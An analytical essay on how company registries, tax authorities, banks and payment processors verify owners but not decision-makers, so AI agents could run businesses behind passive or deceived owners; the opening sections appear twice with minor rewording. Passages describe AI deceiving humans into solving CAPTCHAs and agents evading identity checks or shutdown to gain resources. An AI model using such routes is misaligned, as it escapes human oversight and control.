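# Passive and deceived owners of AI-run businesses as a gap in identity-based financial controls

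## What identity checks on a business are, and what kind of owner they assume

Company registries, tax authorities, banks and payment firms use identity checks to find out which people are behind a company. The best known is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a financial firm checks who a customer is when they open an account. If the customer is a company, the firm usually also wants to know its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it, regardless of whose name is on the shares.

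The checks exist mainly because criminals use companies to conceal who they are. A company can hold accounts and sign contracts, costs little to set up, and suits people who don't want to use their own names. Shell companies have no premises, few or no staff and little business. Most in the US are legitimate, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026), but launderers use them to pass off criminal transfers as business payments. Launderers also hide behind owners who are money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts, knowingly or not. One network in the assessment laundered over $92 million by sending couriers to deposit cash in shell companies' accounts. In another case, prosecutors charged two Iranians with paying for drone parts through at least three companies in the United Arab Emirates, which hid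 the sanctioned buyers.

All of this concerns humans who hide behind companies, but AI agents raise a different problem. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. It can answer customers, set prices and send invoices for a company whose owner is a real person with a real passport. Anyone who checks that company learns who the owner is, but not whether the owner makes any decisions.

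### Where a new company meets the checks

Take a small company that translates product manuals and sells the work online. Its only owner sets it up in the United States as a limited liability company (LLC).

Every state requires a company to file with its registry when it forms, but the contents of the filing vary widely, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Thirty states require the name and address of an LLC's members (its owners) or of its managers. Delaware collects neither, but it requires the company's registered agent, who accepts legal papers on its behalf, to take steps to verify the identity of the customer forming it. GAO counted only six states that set ownership thresholds or mention beneficial owners.

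Congress had created a federal register to fill this gap, and the original 2022 rule would have covered about 32.6 million companies. In March 2025 the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, exempted US companies, which left roughly 20,000 foreign ones. The exemption became permanent in August 2026, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that FinCEN would also delete what US persons had already reported.

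Britain, by contrast, requires anyone who has become a company director or a "person with significant control" since 18 November 2025 to verify their identity, as the UK registry, Companies House (2025), announced. Most people can do it in minutes with a passport or driving licence. People already in those roles were given a transition period, which is due to end on 17 November 2026 according to PKF Francis Clark's *Companies House identity verification* (2026). *Companies House identity verification* (2025), from the accountancy body ACCA, sums up the aim as the question "Is this person who they say they are?"

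In the United States, the translation company needs a tax number. To get one from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), it must name a "responsible party". The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* describes this as someone who owns or controls the company and directly or indirectly manages its money. A private company must name a human being, and one name is enough. IRS officials told GAO that the application for this number is the only IRS form that deliberately collects beneficial ownership information.

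The bank must do more under the rule summarised in FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. It must identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus one individual who controls it (the rule's "control prong"), and verify their identities. In a one-person company, these are the same person. The bank must also understand what the account is for and keep checking its activity for signs of crime (transaction monitoring).

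The last check comes from the payment processor, which lets the company take cards. Stripe's *Identity verification for connected accounts* gives a typical list for a US company: details of the business, including its tax number, of the person opening the account, and of the beneficial owners. Stripe may also ask for a scan of a government ID, and it can pause payouts if it doesn't receive information it needs later. Stripe's *Company beneficial ownership and director requirement* explains that in some countries it also checks the owners against the national registry to prevent money laundering and tax evasion.

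Four organisations have now looked at the translation company, largely at the same facts. The processor takes the tax number from the IRS and, in some places, the ownership from the registry. Agreement between the four is good evidence that the owner exists, but it does not amount to four independent checks on who runs the firm.

### Three kinds of owner with the same papers

Regulators have long known that the person named on a company's documents may not be the one making its decisions. A nominee, or straw man, holds a company or an office in name on behalf of somebody else. The international standards, which CFATF's *Nominee Arrangements* (2024) summarises for Caribbean regulators, call this other party the nominator, who instructs the nominee. According to Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a firm must establish which natural person the nominee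 ultimately acts for. GAO recounts a typical case, in which the head of a California financial firm pleaded guilty in 2020 after directing others to open accounts as nominees to conceal his control.

When the nominee rules work, it is because there is a human to find. In the following three invented cases, an AI agent does the translation company's daily work, and each case has a different owner.

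The first kind of owner makes the main decisions herself. She uses the agent to draft quotes and chase late payers, but she picks the markets, sets the prices and turns down customers whose stories she doesn't like. Even if the agent does nine tenths of the work, the business is still fully hers.

A passive owner is a real, correctly identified owner who knows what the business is but leaves its decisions to an AI agent. For example, an owner tells the agent in January to "grow the translation business" and then checks the bank balance about once a month. The agent switches from translating manuals to translating legal documents, hires two freelancers and moves the company's savings to another provider. The owner would probably approve of all these changes, but he doesn't know about them because he doesn't read his email.

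A deceived owner is also a real, correctly identified person, but is misled about what the business does, or about who or what directs it. Suppose a man sets up the translation company with a partner he met online, an AI agent that he believes is a woman in Lisbon. The agent finds the customers and sets the prices, and the man signs the necessary documents.

A bank officer comparing the three files would see a genuine passport, a valid tax number, a state filing and a sole shareholder in each. The deceived owner might be mistaken about what his company does and so describe it wrongly, but he would do so in good faith, and his description would look like anyone else's.

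A deceived owner may well be a nominee if a human fraudster operates the agent, and the usual remedy of looking behind the nominee to find the fraudster then applies. The case is harder to classify if nobody operates the agent, or if its operator gave it an unrelated task and doesn't know it started a translation business. Under the standard that CFATF summarises, a nominator is an individual, a group or a legal person, and an AI agent is none of these. An investigator who looked behind the owner for the human in charge would end up back at the owner.

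An owner can also shift gradually from one of the three kinds to another. Someone can open a company, run it closely for a year and then become passive without any document changing. The IRS requires a business to report a new responsible party within 60 days, but here there is no new party to report. Since February 2026, GAO notes, FinCEN has let banks skip the ownership check when an existing customer opens another account, unless they learn of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information or their own risk procedures call for a new check.

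Passive and deceived ownership is a different problem from false identity, although discussions of AI and fraud often conflate them. A false identity is either stolen from a real person who doesn't know about the application, or invented. The Treasury's assessment reports that criminals already use AI tools to create identities. This is a serious problem, but better identity checks can catch it because the face, document and record don't all match. Companies House introduced verification to make these frauds harder. A passive owner would pass even the strictest in-person check, because they are a real person presenting their own documents.

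In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Andres Knobel, a researcher at the Tax Justice Network, describes a scale of human involvement in companies. At one end is an artisan who sells shoes without a company. Further along are owners who hide behind layers of offshore firms, and at the far end is a company with no human in it. For that last case, Knobel proposes requiring at least one human, ideally a local resident who turns up in person, when a company forms and whenever it changes hands.

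That would stop an agent with a forged passport. But the translation company with a passive owner meets the proposed requirement in full. It sits near the innocent end of Knobel's scale because one individual openly owns one company, yet an AI makes its decisions, as in the humanless company at the other end. Knobel might not mind, since much of the requirement's purpose is to have someone to hold liable.

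### Why AI safety researchers care about the checks

Bank compliance matters to AI safety because software cannot hold an ordinary bank account in its own name. Knobel points out that AI agents have no formal way to acquire an official name and address, and the UK form for starting a company requires both from each initial shareholder. Payment systems also require government-issued identification and phone numbers, and even where an agent could pass these checks, a person usually has to step in. *Beyond the Sum* (2025), a paper in favour of letting agents trade more freely, treats this as a defect of the infrastructure. From a safety point of view, it looks more like an unintended safeguard.

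The underlying worry is loss of control, in which very powerful AI systems pursue goals nobody intended, without human oversight or permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this hypothetical and uncertain, but adds that many experts take it seriously. Such a system would need resources. With money, it could rent computers to run on and pay people to do what it cannot do itself.

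*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, lists identity verification as one of the few remaining obstacles to "autonomous replication" by the models of its day, in which an AI copies itself across the internet and keeps running without help. The survey relies on tests from 2023, and its picture of what models can do is badly out of date. I think the identity obstacle still holds better than the others for an honest applicant, because no amount of skill gives software a legal identity. However, an AI can lie about having one or work through somebody who does.

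## What identity checks on a business are, and what kind of owner they assume

Company registries, tax authorities, banks and payment firms use identity checks to find out which people are behind a company. The best known is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a financial firm checks who a customer is when they open an account. If the customer is a company, the firm usually also wants to know its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, regardless of whose name is on the shares.

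The checks exist mainly because of crime. A company can hold accounts and sign contracts, costs little to set up, and lets people avoid using their own names. Most US shell companies (companies with no premises, few or no staff and little business of their own) are legitimate, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026). But launderers use them to disguise criminal transfers as business payments. Launderers also hide behind owners who are money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts, knowingly or not. One network in the assessment laundered over $92 million, using couriers who deposited cash into shell companies' accounts. In another case, prosecutors charged two Iranians over payments for drone parts that allegedly ran through at least three companies in the United Arab Emirates to hide the sanctioned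 buyers.

All of this concerns humans who hide behind companies. AI agents raise a different problem. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. It can answer customers, set prices and send invoices for a company whose owner is a real person with a real passport. Anyone who checks that company learns who the owner is, but not whether the owner decides anything.

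### Where a new company meets the checks

Take a small company that translates product manuals and sells the work online. Its only owner sets it up in the United States as a limited liability company (LLC).

A new company first files with a state registry. Every state requires this filing, but the contents vary widely, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office. Thirty states require the name and address of an LLC's members (its owners) or of its managers. Delaware collects neither, but it requires the company's registered agent, who accepts legal papers for the company, to take steps to verify the identity of the customer forming it. By GAO's count, only six states set ownership thresholds or mention beneficial owners at all.

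Congress created a federal register to fill this gap, and the original 2022 rule would have covered about 32.6 million companies. In March 2025 the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, exempted US companies, leaving roughly 20,000 foreign ones covered. The exemption became permanent in August 2026. FinCEN will also delete the information US persons already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

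In Britain, anyone who has become a company director or a "person with significant control" since 18 November 2025 must verify their identity, as the UK registry, Companies House (2025), announced. Most people can do it in minutes with a passport or driving licence. People already in those roles got a transition period, due to end on 17 November 2026 according to PKF Francis Clark's *Companies House identity verification* (2026). The accountancy body ACCA, in its own *Companies House identity verification* (2025), says the aim is to answer the question "Is this person who they say they are?"

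In the United States, the translation company needs a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). To get one, it must name a "responsible party", whom the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* describes as someone who owns or controls the company and directly or indirectly manages its money. A private company's responsible party must be a human being, and the company needs to name only one. IRS officials told GAO that the application for this number is the only IRS form that deliberately collects any beneficial ownership information.

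The bank must identify and verify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus one individual who controls it (the "control prong"), under the rule summarised in FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. In a one-person company, the owner and the controller are usually the same individual. The bank must also understand what the account is for and keep checking its activity for signs of crime, which is called transaction monitoring.

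The last check comes from the payment processor, which lets the company take cards. Stripe's *Identity verification for connected accounts* gives a typical list of what a US company must provide, which covers the business (including its tax number), the person opening the account, and the beneficial owners. Stripe may also ask for a scan of a government ID, and it can pause payouts if it doesn't receive information it needs later. Stripe's *Company beneficial ownership and director requirement* explains that in some countries Stripe also compares the owners with the national registry to prevent money laundering and tax evasion.

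Four organisations have checked the translation company, largely using the same facts. The processor takes the tax number from the IRS and, in some places, the ownership from the registry. Their agreement is good evidence that the owner exists, but it hardly amounts to four independent checks on who runs the firm.

### Three kinds of owner with the same papers

Regulators have long known that the person named on a company's papers may not be the one who makes its decisions. A nominee, or straw man, holds a company or an office in name on behalf of someone else. Under the international standards, which CFATF's *Nominee Arrangements* (2024) summarises for Caribbean regulators, the nominee takes instructions from that person, called the nominator. The remedy is to establish which natural person the nominee ultimately acts for, as Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements*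 (2024) sets out. GAO describes a typical case, in which the head of a California financial firm pleaded guilty in 2020 after directing others to open accounts as nominees to conceal his control.

When the nominee rules work, it is because there is a human to find. In the three invented cases that follow, an AI agent does the translation company's daily work, and each case has a different owner.

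The first kind of owner makes the business's decisions. She uses the agent to draft quotes and chase late payers, but she picks the markets, sets the prices and turns down customers whose stories she doubts. The agent may do most of the work, but she still both owns and runs the business.

A passive owner is a real, correctly identified owner who knows what the business is but leaves its decisions to an AI agent. For example, one owner told his agent in January to "grow the translation business" and has since checked the bank balance about once a month. The agent has switched from translating manuals to translating legal documents, hired two freelancers and changed the company's supplier. The owner would probably approve of all these changes, but he hasn't read the emails about them.

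A deceived owner is also a real person who has been correctly identified, but somebody or something has misled him about what the business does, or about who or what directs it. Suppose a man sets up the translation company with a partner he met online. He believes the partner is a woman in Lisbon, but it is an AI agent. The agent finds the customers and sets the prices, and the man signs any documents that need a signature.

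A bank officer comparing the three files would find that each has a genuine passport, a valid tax number, a state filing and one person who owns the whole company. The deceived owner might describe the business incorrectly if he is mistaken about what it does, but he would do so in good faith, and his description would look like anyone else's.

If a human fraudster operates the agent, the deceived owner may well be an ordinary nominee, and the existing remedy of looking behind him for the fraudster applies. His status is less clear if nobody operates the agent, or if its operator set it an unrelated task and does not know it went into the translation business. A nominator, in the standard that CFATF summarises, is an individual, a group or a legal person, and an AI agent is none of these. An investigator who looked behind the owner for the human in charge would end up back at the owner.

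An owner can also change from one of the three kinds to another over time. Someone can start a company, run it closely for a year and then become passive without any document changing. The IRS requires a business to report a new responsible party within 60 days, but here there is no new party to report. Banks have also had less reason to recheck ownership since February 2026. GAO notes that FinCEN now lets them skip the check when an existing customer opens another account, unless they learn of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information or their own risk procedures call for a new check.

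False identity is a separate problem from passive ownership. An applicant may use the details of a real person who knows nothing about it, or invent a person entirely. The Treasury's assessment reports that criminals already use AI tools to create identities. Better identity checks can catch these frauds because the face, document and records don't all match, and Companies House introduced verification partly to make such frauds harder. A passive owner would pass even the strictest identity check, because their identity is real.

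In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Andres Knobel, a researcher at the Tax Justice Network, describes a scale of human involvement in companies. It starts with an artisan who sells shoes without a company, passes through owners who hide behind layers of offshore firms, and ends with a company that has no human in it. For that last case, Knobel proposes requiring at least one human, perhaps a local resident who turns up in person, when a company forms and whenever it changes hands.

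That would stop an agent with a forged passport. But the translation company with a passive owner fully meets the proposed requirement. It sits near the innocent end of Knobel's scale because one individual openly owns one company, yet an AI makes its decisions, as in the humanless company at the other end. Knobel might not mind, since much of the point of the requirement is to have someone to hold liable.

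### Why AI safety researchers care about the checks

Bank compliance matters to AI safety because software can't hold an account in its own name. According to Knobel's article in ACAMS Today, AI agents have no formal way to acquire an official name and address, and the UK form for starting a company requires both from each initial shareholder. Payment systems also require government-issued identification and phone numbers, and even where an agent could get through these checks, a human usually has to step in. *Beyond the Sum* (2025), a paper on the economic potential of AI agents, treats these requirements as a barrier, but from a safety point of view they look more like an unintended safeguard.

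The underlying worry is loss of control, in which very powerful AI systems pursue unintended goals without human oversight or permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this hypothetical and uncertain, but adds that many experts take it seriously. Such a system would need resources. With money, it could rent computers to run on and hire people to do what it cannot do itself.

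*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, lists identity verification among the few remaining obstacles to "autonomous replication" by the models of its day, in which an AI copies itself across computer systems and keeps running without help. The survey relies on tests of models as old as GPT-4, and its account of AI capabilities is badly out of date. Identity verification remains more of an obstacle than the others it lists, because software can't gain a legal identity by becoming more capable, though an AI can lie about having one or work through someone who does.

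AI models have deceived people into acting for them on a small scale. In tests from 2023 that the survey cites, models claimed a vision impairment to persuade humans to help them with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. That favour takes only a minute, so the tests show little about whether anyone would open a company for a stranger.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) helps show how much of the barrier remains once a willing human has opened the account. It defines its subject as an AI system that sustains itself without ongoing human participation, and one of the required properties is that it can earn and spend "without a fixed human sponsor". An agent in a passive owner's company already works without much participation, but it does have a sponsor, who can still close the account. The paper's self-sovereign agent, by contrast, could move from one computer system to another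 and leave no single actor able to shut it down easily. But an owner who never checks on the business has little occasion to use his power to close the account, and one with a false picture of the business may see no reason to.

### Three views of the gap

One reasonable view is that identity checks on a business don't establish who makes its decisions. The checks identify a person, and everyone who relies on them assumes that person is the decision-maker. When the company uses an AI agent, that assumption can be false even if nobody has lied.

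Another view is that the checks exist to ensure that someone is legally responsible. Somebody must answer to the tax office, the creditors and the police, and an inattentive owner can do that as well as an attentive one. Knobel leans toward this view in calling for a human who is "involved—and liable". PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) also lends it some support, stating that existing US law cannot hold an agent responsible when something goes wrong.

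The third view is that limits on delegated authority keep the human in charge. Delegated authority is permission an owner gives an agent to act within stated limits, such as a spending cap. On this view, the owner need not make each decision, as long as the limits are the owner's and they hold. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) builds on the idea with a "know your agent" check, which covers the legal person behind an agent, what the agent may spend and who can stop it. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports a warning from Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, that "know your agent" is the next compliance challenge for banks.

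The three views disagree on four questions. The first is whether an AI agent can run a business whose owner does not make the decisions. The second is whether a passive or deceived owner would notice if something went wrong in such a business. The third is whether agentic payment tools, which let an agent take or spend money from an account a human or company opened, widen the gap. The fourth is whether any check could show that a human makes the decisions, since existing checks show only that a human is there.

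## The view that the checks find a person but not a decision-maker

A bank can properly carry out every identity check that the law requires on a small company and still not know whether any human makes the company's decisions. People who hold this view can make their case from the wording of the rules alone, without accusing banks of carelessness or owners of fraud. The US rule for banks is the hardest test of this view because, unlike many identity rules, it separately requires the company to name a person who runs it.

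### What a US bank has to find out

Section 1010.230 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced as of June 2026 in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, requires a bank to identify a company's beneficial owners when the company opens an account. It defines beneficial owners in two ways. The ownership prong covers every individual who directly or indirectly holds 25 percent or more of the company's equity, so there may be up to four such people, or none. The control prong covers "a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company. The rule's examples are job titles, such as chief executive, president, treasurer or managing member (an owner who also manages an LLC), but someone without such a title also qualifies if they regularly perform similar functions.

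The ownership test reveals little about who makes decisions. Knobel, in *Beneficial ownership definitions*, gives the example of a company in which Paul holds 30 percent and Mary 70. Both count as beneficial owners under a 25 percent threshold, although Mary has the majority of the votes and Paul controls nothing. Recording Paul is still useful because investigators may need to recover assets from him or ask how he paid for his shares. But when a bank identifies a 25 percent owner, it learns that the person has a stake and nothing about their role in running the business.

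The control prong looks more promising. It requires the company to name an individual with *responsibility* to control it, and much of the argument depends on that word. People can be responsible for things they never do. A landlord, for example, is responsible for the boiler in a flat he hasn't visited for years.

The bank gets the names from whoever opens the account on the company's behalf. That person provides the information on a standard form or in another way and certifies that it is accurate "to the best of the individual's knowledge". For each beneficial owner, the bank collects a name, a date of birth, an address and a Social Security number or other government number, according to the FAQs that FinCEN (2026) reissued in May. It then verifies each owner's identity from documents or other records.

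The bank has to verify only the identity of the people named as owning and running the company. It may rely on the customer's word that they really do so, unless it knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on the information. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2018) states that a bank "need not independently investigate" a customer's ownership structure. It also gives an example in which two holding companies each own half of a customer. One shareholder, Betty, holds 40 percent of one holding company and a third of the other, which gives her an indirect stake of 36⅔ percent and makes her a beneficial owner. Two other shareholders, with 16⅔ percent each, fall below the threshold. FinCEN offers no comparable method for working out who controls a company, and the bank needs only one name, which the customer supplies.

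### Why nobody has to lie

When the passive owner of the translation company opened the account, he stated that he owned the whole company and was its managing member. Both statements were true and still are, and the passport was his own.

Even if he had told the bank officer that software would run everything, his answers on the form would probably still have been accurate, since he would still have owned the company and been its managing member. The officer might have asked more questions, and FinCEN confirms that banks may adopt stricter procedures than the rule requires. But the officer could also have opened the account without asking more and still complied with the rule.

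The deceived owner believes that a woman in Lisbon directs the business, but his partner is really an AI agent. If a bank officer asked him who ran the company, he might honestly name her. The officer would then ask for her date of birth and a government ID number, and the deception would probably be discovered. So the control prong could catch this owner, though more or less by accident. It often won't, because the bank needs only one individual with significant responsibility, and he is the managing member and signs the documents. He can name himself in good faith and never mention her, since he certifies only what he knows.

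Both owners differ from a straw man in this respect. When FinCEN issued the rule in 2016, it stated that a company must identify its ultimate beneficial owners and not "nominees" or "straw men", and it repeated this in the May 2026 FAQs. The prohibition presupposes two people, the one named on the form and the one who should be. If a fraudster pays a student to pose as a company's owner, the form should name the fraudster instead of the student. With a passive owner, however, there is no other person to name.

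Absentee owners existed long before AI agents. Someone can own a restaurant, live abroad and leave everything to a hired manager. The manager then does the work that the control prong describes, and the restaurant can name her to the bank. A lazy or badly advised owner might name himself instead, but a diligent bank could still get the correct answer. If an AI agent replaces the manager, the owner is the only human left to name. This is probably the best reason to think that AI agents create a new problem for the checks, because until recently a company that was actively trading almost always had a human somewhere who knew what it was doing.

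FinCEN has already dealt with managers that aren't human, namely companies that manage investment funds. When a fund's manager is a company, the bank must identify an individual who controls that company. For the translation company, the same method would identify whoever set up the agent, which is the owner.

The rule also doesn't cover sole traders, such as a translator who works under her own name without a company. FinCEN explains that such a business isn't legally separate from its owner, so nothing inherently obscures the ownership. The translator could hand all her work to an AI agent and the beneficial ownership questions would still not apply to her. This exclusion fits the aim of exposing hidden owners, but would make very little sense if the aim were to find out who makes the decisions. Critics of this view can fairly reply that the checks shouldn't be faulted for failing to identify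 decision-makers, since that was never their purpose. Supporters can accept this and still object when a bank or an investigator treats a completed form as evidence that a human is in charge.

### What changed in 2026

Until February 2026, a US bank had to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opened another account, even if the bank had done so recently. FinCEN defended this requirement in 2016 on the grounds that a new account was a convenient time to get current information. Banks disliked the requirement, and FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) quotes a complaint from the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, about the burden on banks that open several accounts for one customer on the same day.

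The order of 13 February ended routine repeat checks, except where information is doubtful or a bank's own risk procedures call for them. FinCEN conceded that repeat checks might produce useful information, but judged them increasingly inconsistent with rules that are meant to be based on risk.

The order changes little for a passive owner, because each repeated check consisted of the same questions, to which he would have given the same true answers. Under the 2018 guidance, the customer could already confirm, in speech or in writing, that the old information was still right. The order did remove an occasion on which a bank officer, talking to an owner about a second account, might have noticed that he didn't know what his company now sold. Nobody could rely on that, though, since the company could send a representative who wasn't the owner.

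The May FAQs matter more after the account opens. Banks have no fixed schedule for updating customer information, and a routine review doesn't by itself oblige them to ask about ownership again. They must ask when they learn of something relevant to the customer's risk, such as a possible change of owner. An owner who stops reading his email still owns the business, so the bank has no change of ownership to notice.

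On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed a further revision that would write the February relief into the rule, with comments due by 19 January 2027. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), it would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number, and would confirm that they may ask about a beneficial owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) describes this permission more broadly, as covering additional information about owners that helps a bank reduce risk. A bank could perhaps use it to ask what an owner leaves to an AI agent, but it can already do that today. The specific additions all concern who the owner is. WilmerHale sees little value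 in repeatedly collecting the same information, and someone worried about passive owners has no reason to disagree.

The federal ownership register, by contrast, would have included a broader question. The Corporate Transparency Act, the 2021 law behind the register, counts every individual who exercises substantial control over a company as a beneficial owner. A deceived owner who took that question seriously would have had to report the woman in Lisbon. The passive owner's entry would have been correct but no more informative than his bank form.

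FinCEN's August 2026 rule ended that duty for US companies. The register now covers only foreign companies and their foreign owners, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. The rule exempts 99.9 percent of businesses, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), and FinCEN plans to purge their data by February 2027. Illinois and Oregon lead a coalition of 21 attorneys general who sued in October to overturn the rule. The Act is still law, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear two challenges to it, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports. If the states win, investigators will regain a good tool against hidden owners, but it would give them only some help with deceived owners and almost none with passive ones.

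### The international, British and European tests

The US rule is a version of a standard set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose money laundering standards most countries follow. FATF's Recommendation 10 gives banks a three-step test. The bank first looks for the people who have a controlling ownership interest. If it doubts that they are the true beneficial owners, or if nobody controls the company through ownership, it looks for people who control the company by other means. If it finds no such person, it identifies the most senior manager.

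For the translation company, most banks would stop at the ownership step, because one man owns everything. A bank that had doubts and went on would look for another natural person with control, find none, and then turn to the most senior manager, who is the same man. Knobel complains that many countries have in practice reduced "ownership or control" to "controlling ownership", so officials stop looking once they find a large shareholder. That is a serious fault when a human controls the company from behind the shareholder, but when the owner is passive, even the most thorough search would find only the owner.

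Britain comes closest to identifying the decision-maker. A person with significant control there must meet at least one of several conditions. Some are mechanical, such as holding more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, or having the right to appoint or remove most of the board. Another covers anyone who has the right to exercise significant influence or control over the company, or who actually exercises it. "Actually exercises" would describe the AI agent fairly well, but only individuals and certain legal entities can be registered. The owner qualifies through his shares regardless of what he does, and he must verify his identity, as he must if he is a director. The transition period should now be over, so the requirement should apply to old companies as well as new ones. British directors also owe their companies legal duties, which matter more to those who see the checks as a way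 to hold somebody responsible.

The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from 10 July 2027. It sets the ownership threshold at 25 percent or more and requires banks to look for control by means other than ownership, even when they have already found a large shareholder. That answers much of Knobel's complaint. The regulation also requires banks to update customer information at least every year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for the rest. A European bank will therefore have to contact a passive owner again eventually, while a US bank may never have to. But the EU definition is also limited to natural persons, and a passive owner can truthfully confirm that he still holds all the shares.

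### One company, check by check

The table lists the US checks on the translation company and its passive owner, with the answers he could truthfully give today, eleven months after he last instructed the agent.

| Check | Question | His true answer | What nobody has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| State registry, where it collects names | Who are the company's members or managers? | I am the only member. | Does he manage anything? |
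| Tax number | Which human owns or controls the company and manages its money, directly or indirectly? | I do, through an agent I set up. | When did he last look at what the agent spends? |
| Bank: ownership test | Who holds 25 percent or more? | I hold 100 percent. | Does he take part in decisions? |
| Bank: control prong | Which individual has significant responsibility for running the company? | I do, as managing member. | Who set last month's prices? |
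| Bank: identity | Is he the person he says he is? | Yes. | Does he know what his company is doing? |
| Bank: purpose of the account | What is the account for? | It receives payments for translations. | Who could change the line of business? |
| Payment processor | Who opened the account, and who owns the company? | I did, and I do. | Who or what will use the account each day? |
| Second account at the same bank | None, unless the bank has a reason to check again | None needed | Does he still run the company? |

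The stated purpose of the account is one of two answers that are less secure than the others. If the owner told the bank in January that the company translated product manuals, his description is out of date, because the agent has since moved into legal documents. FinCEN expects banks to use what they learn at the start as a baseline, and to consider whether a later change in activity calls for an update. That might reveal a move into selling cars, but it is less likely to reveal a move into legal translation, because a payment for a translated contract looks much like a payment for a translated manual.

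Under the control prong, an answer that names a managing member who does not manage the company is true only if that person still has "significant responsibility" for it.

### Knobel's case for saying that the founder isn't in control

In a May 2025 article for the Tax Justice Network, Andres Knobel addresses this more directly than the regulators have. He divides the use of AI in companies into four cases. In the first, a human registers and controls a company but uses AI to forge an identity, which Knobel considers much like using a nominee. In the second, a human stays in control but uses AI to register companies automatically, possibly in large numbers. He compares this to the existing trade in shelf companies, which are created to be sold later. In the third, a human registers a company and lets only AI control it. In the fourth, AI both registers and controls the company, perhaps because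 somebody asked an open-source model to make money and it decided that this required a company.

The passive owner belongs under human registration with AI control. So does a deceived owner whose agent has no human fraudster behind it, although Knobel doesn't discuss owners who have been misled.

Knobel compares AI registration and control with circular ownership, an old trick in which Company A owns Company B and Company B owns Company A, so no human appears in the ownership chain. In Knobel's example, John, who set up the arrangement, still manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts, so an investigator can identify him by looking at who acts for the companies. The translation company's ownership chain leads straight to a human, but an investigator who looks at who acts for the company finds software.

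According to Knobel, the owner of a smart contract still counts as the controller because they made the decisions in advance. A smart contract is a program that carries out fixed instructions, such as buying gold below one price and selling it above another. Knobel is concerned instead with AI that has "substantial autonomy", a phrase he takes from the lawyer Lothar Determann, whose definition covers systems that even their developers can't always predict, explain or control with certainty. Knobel argues that a founder with no technical background who simply pays for such a system has no actual influence over the company's decisions and "could not reasonably be considered the beneficial owner based on control".

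He expects that the law may take a "shortcut" and treat the founder as a beneficial owner based on ownership alone. US banks already do this under the 25 percent test, which makes the founder a beneficial owner regardless of what he controls. The control prong arguably adds another shortcut, since a job title is enough to satisfy it.

Knobel's argument is persuasive about the extreme case, but Knobel infers a lack of influence too quickly from unpredictability. The restaurant owner can't predict or fully explain what her manager will do either, but she can still dismiss the manager. The passive owner of the translation company can rewrite his instruction or close the account at any time. The instruction "grow the translation business" falls somewhere between the program that buys gold at a fixed price and a system its founder can't influence at all, because it gives the system a goal but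 settles almost none of the decisions that follow.

Courts have struggled with a similar question about trusts. Knobel describes the *Esteem* case in Jersey, where trustees carried out many requests from the man who had set up the trust and never refused one. The court still found that he didn't control it, because trustees who consider each request in good faith are using their own discretion. Those trustees had the legal power to decide and also made the decisions, whereas in the translation company the owner has the legal power and the agent makes the decisions. It isn't obvious whether a court would treat holding the power or making the decisions as control, and a ruling about Jersey trusts wouldn't bind anyone applying the US bank rule.

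### The argument in steps, and the weakest of them

Stated without reference to any particular country, the argument runs as follows:

1. The rules require a company to name human beings, who qualify by owning part of it or by holding a position in it.
2. Banks must verify who those people are, but may take the customer's word for their role.
3. A passive owner can answer the required questions truthfully, and a deceived owner can answer them honestly.
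4. An AI agent can make the company's decisions in the meantime.
5. So a company can satisfy the checks while no human makes its decisions.

The claims about naming and verifying people come almost directly from the rule texts. Whether an AI agent can run a company is a question about AI that the regulations can't answer. The weakest step in the legal argument is the claim that a passive owner answers truthfully, which is doubtful only under the control prong.

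FinCEN says in its FAQs that the person a company names in this role must hold a senior post, be "responsible for how the organization is run" and be able to find out what the business is doing from day to day. A critic could argue that a passive owner has only a title and therefore gave a false answer when he named himself. On that reading, the law already requires a human decision-maker, and the supposed gap is only a failure to enforce it. Banks could close much of that gap by asking the named person a few questions about the business.

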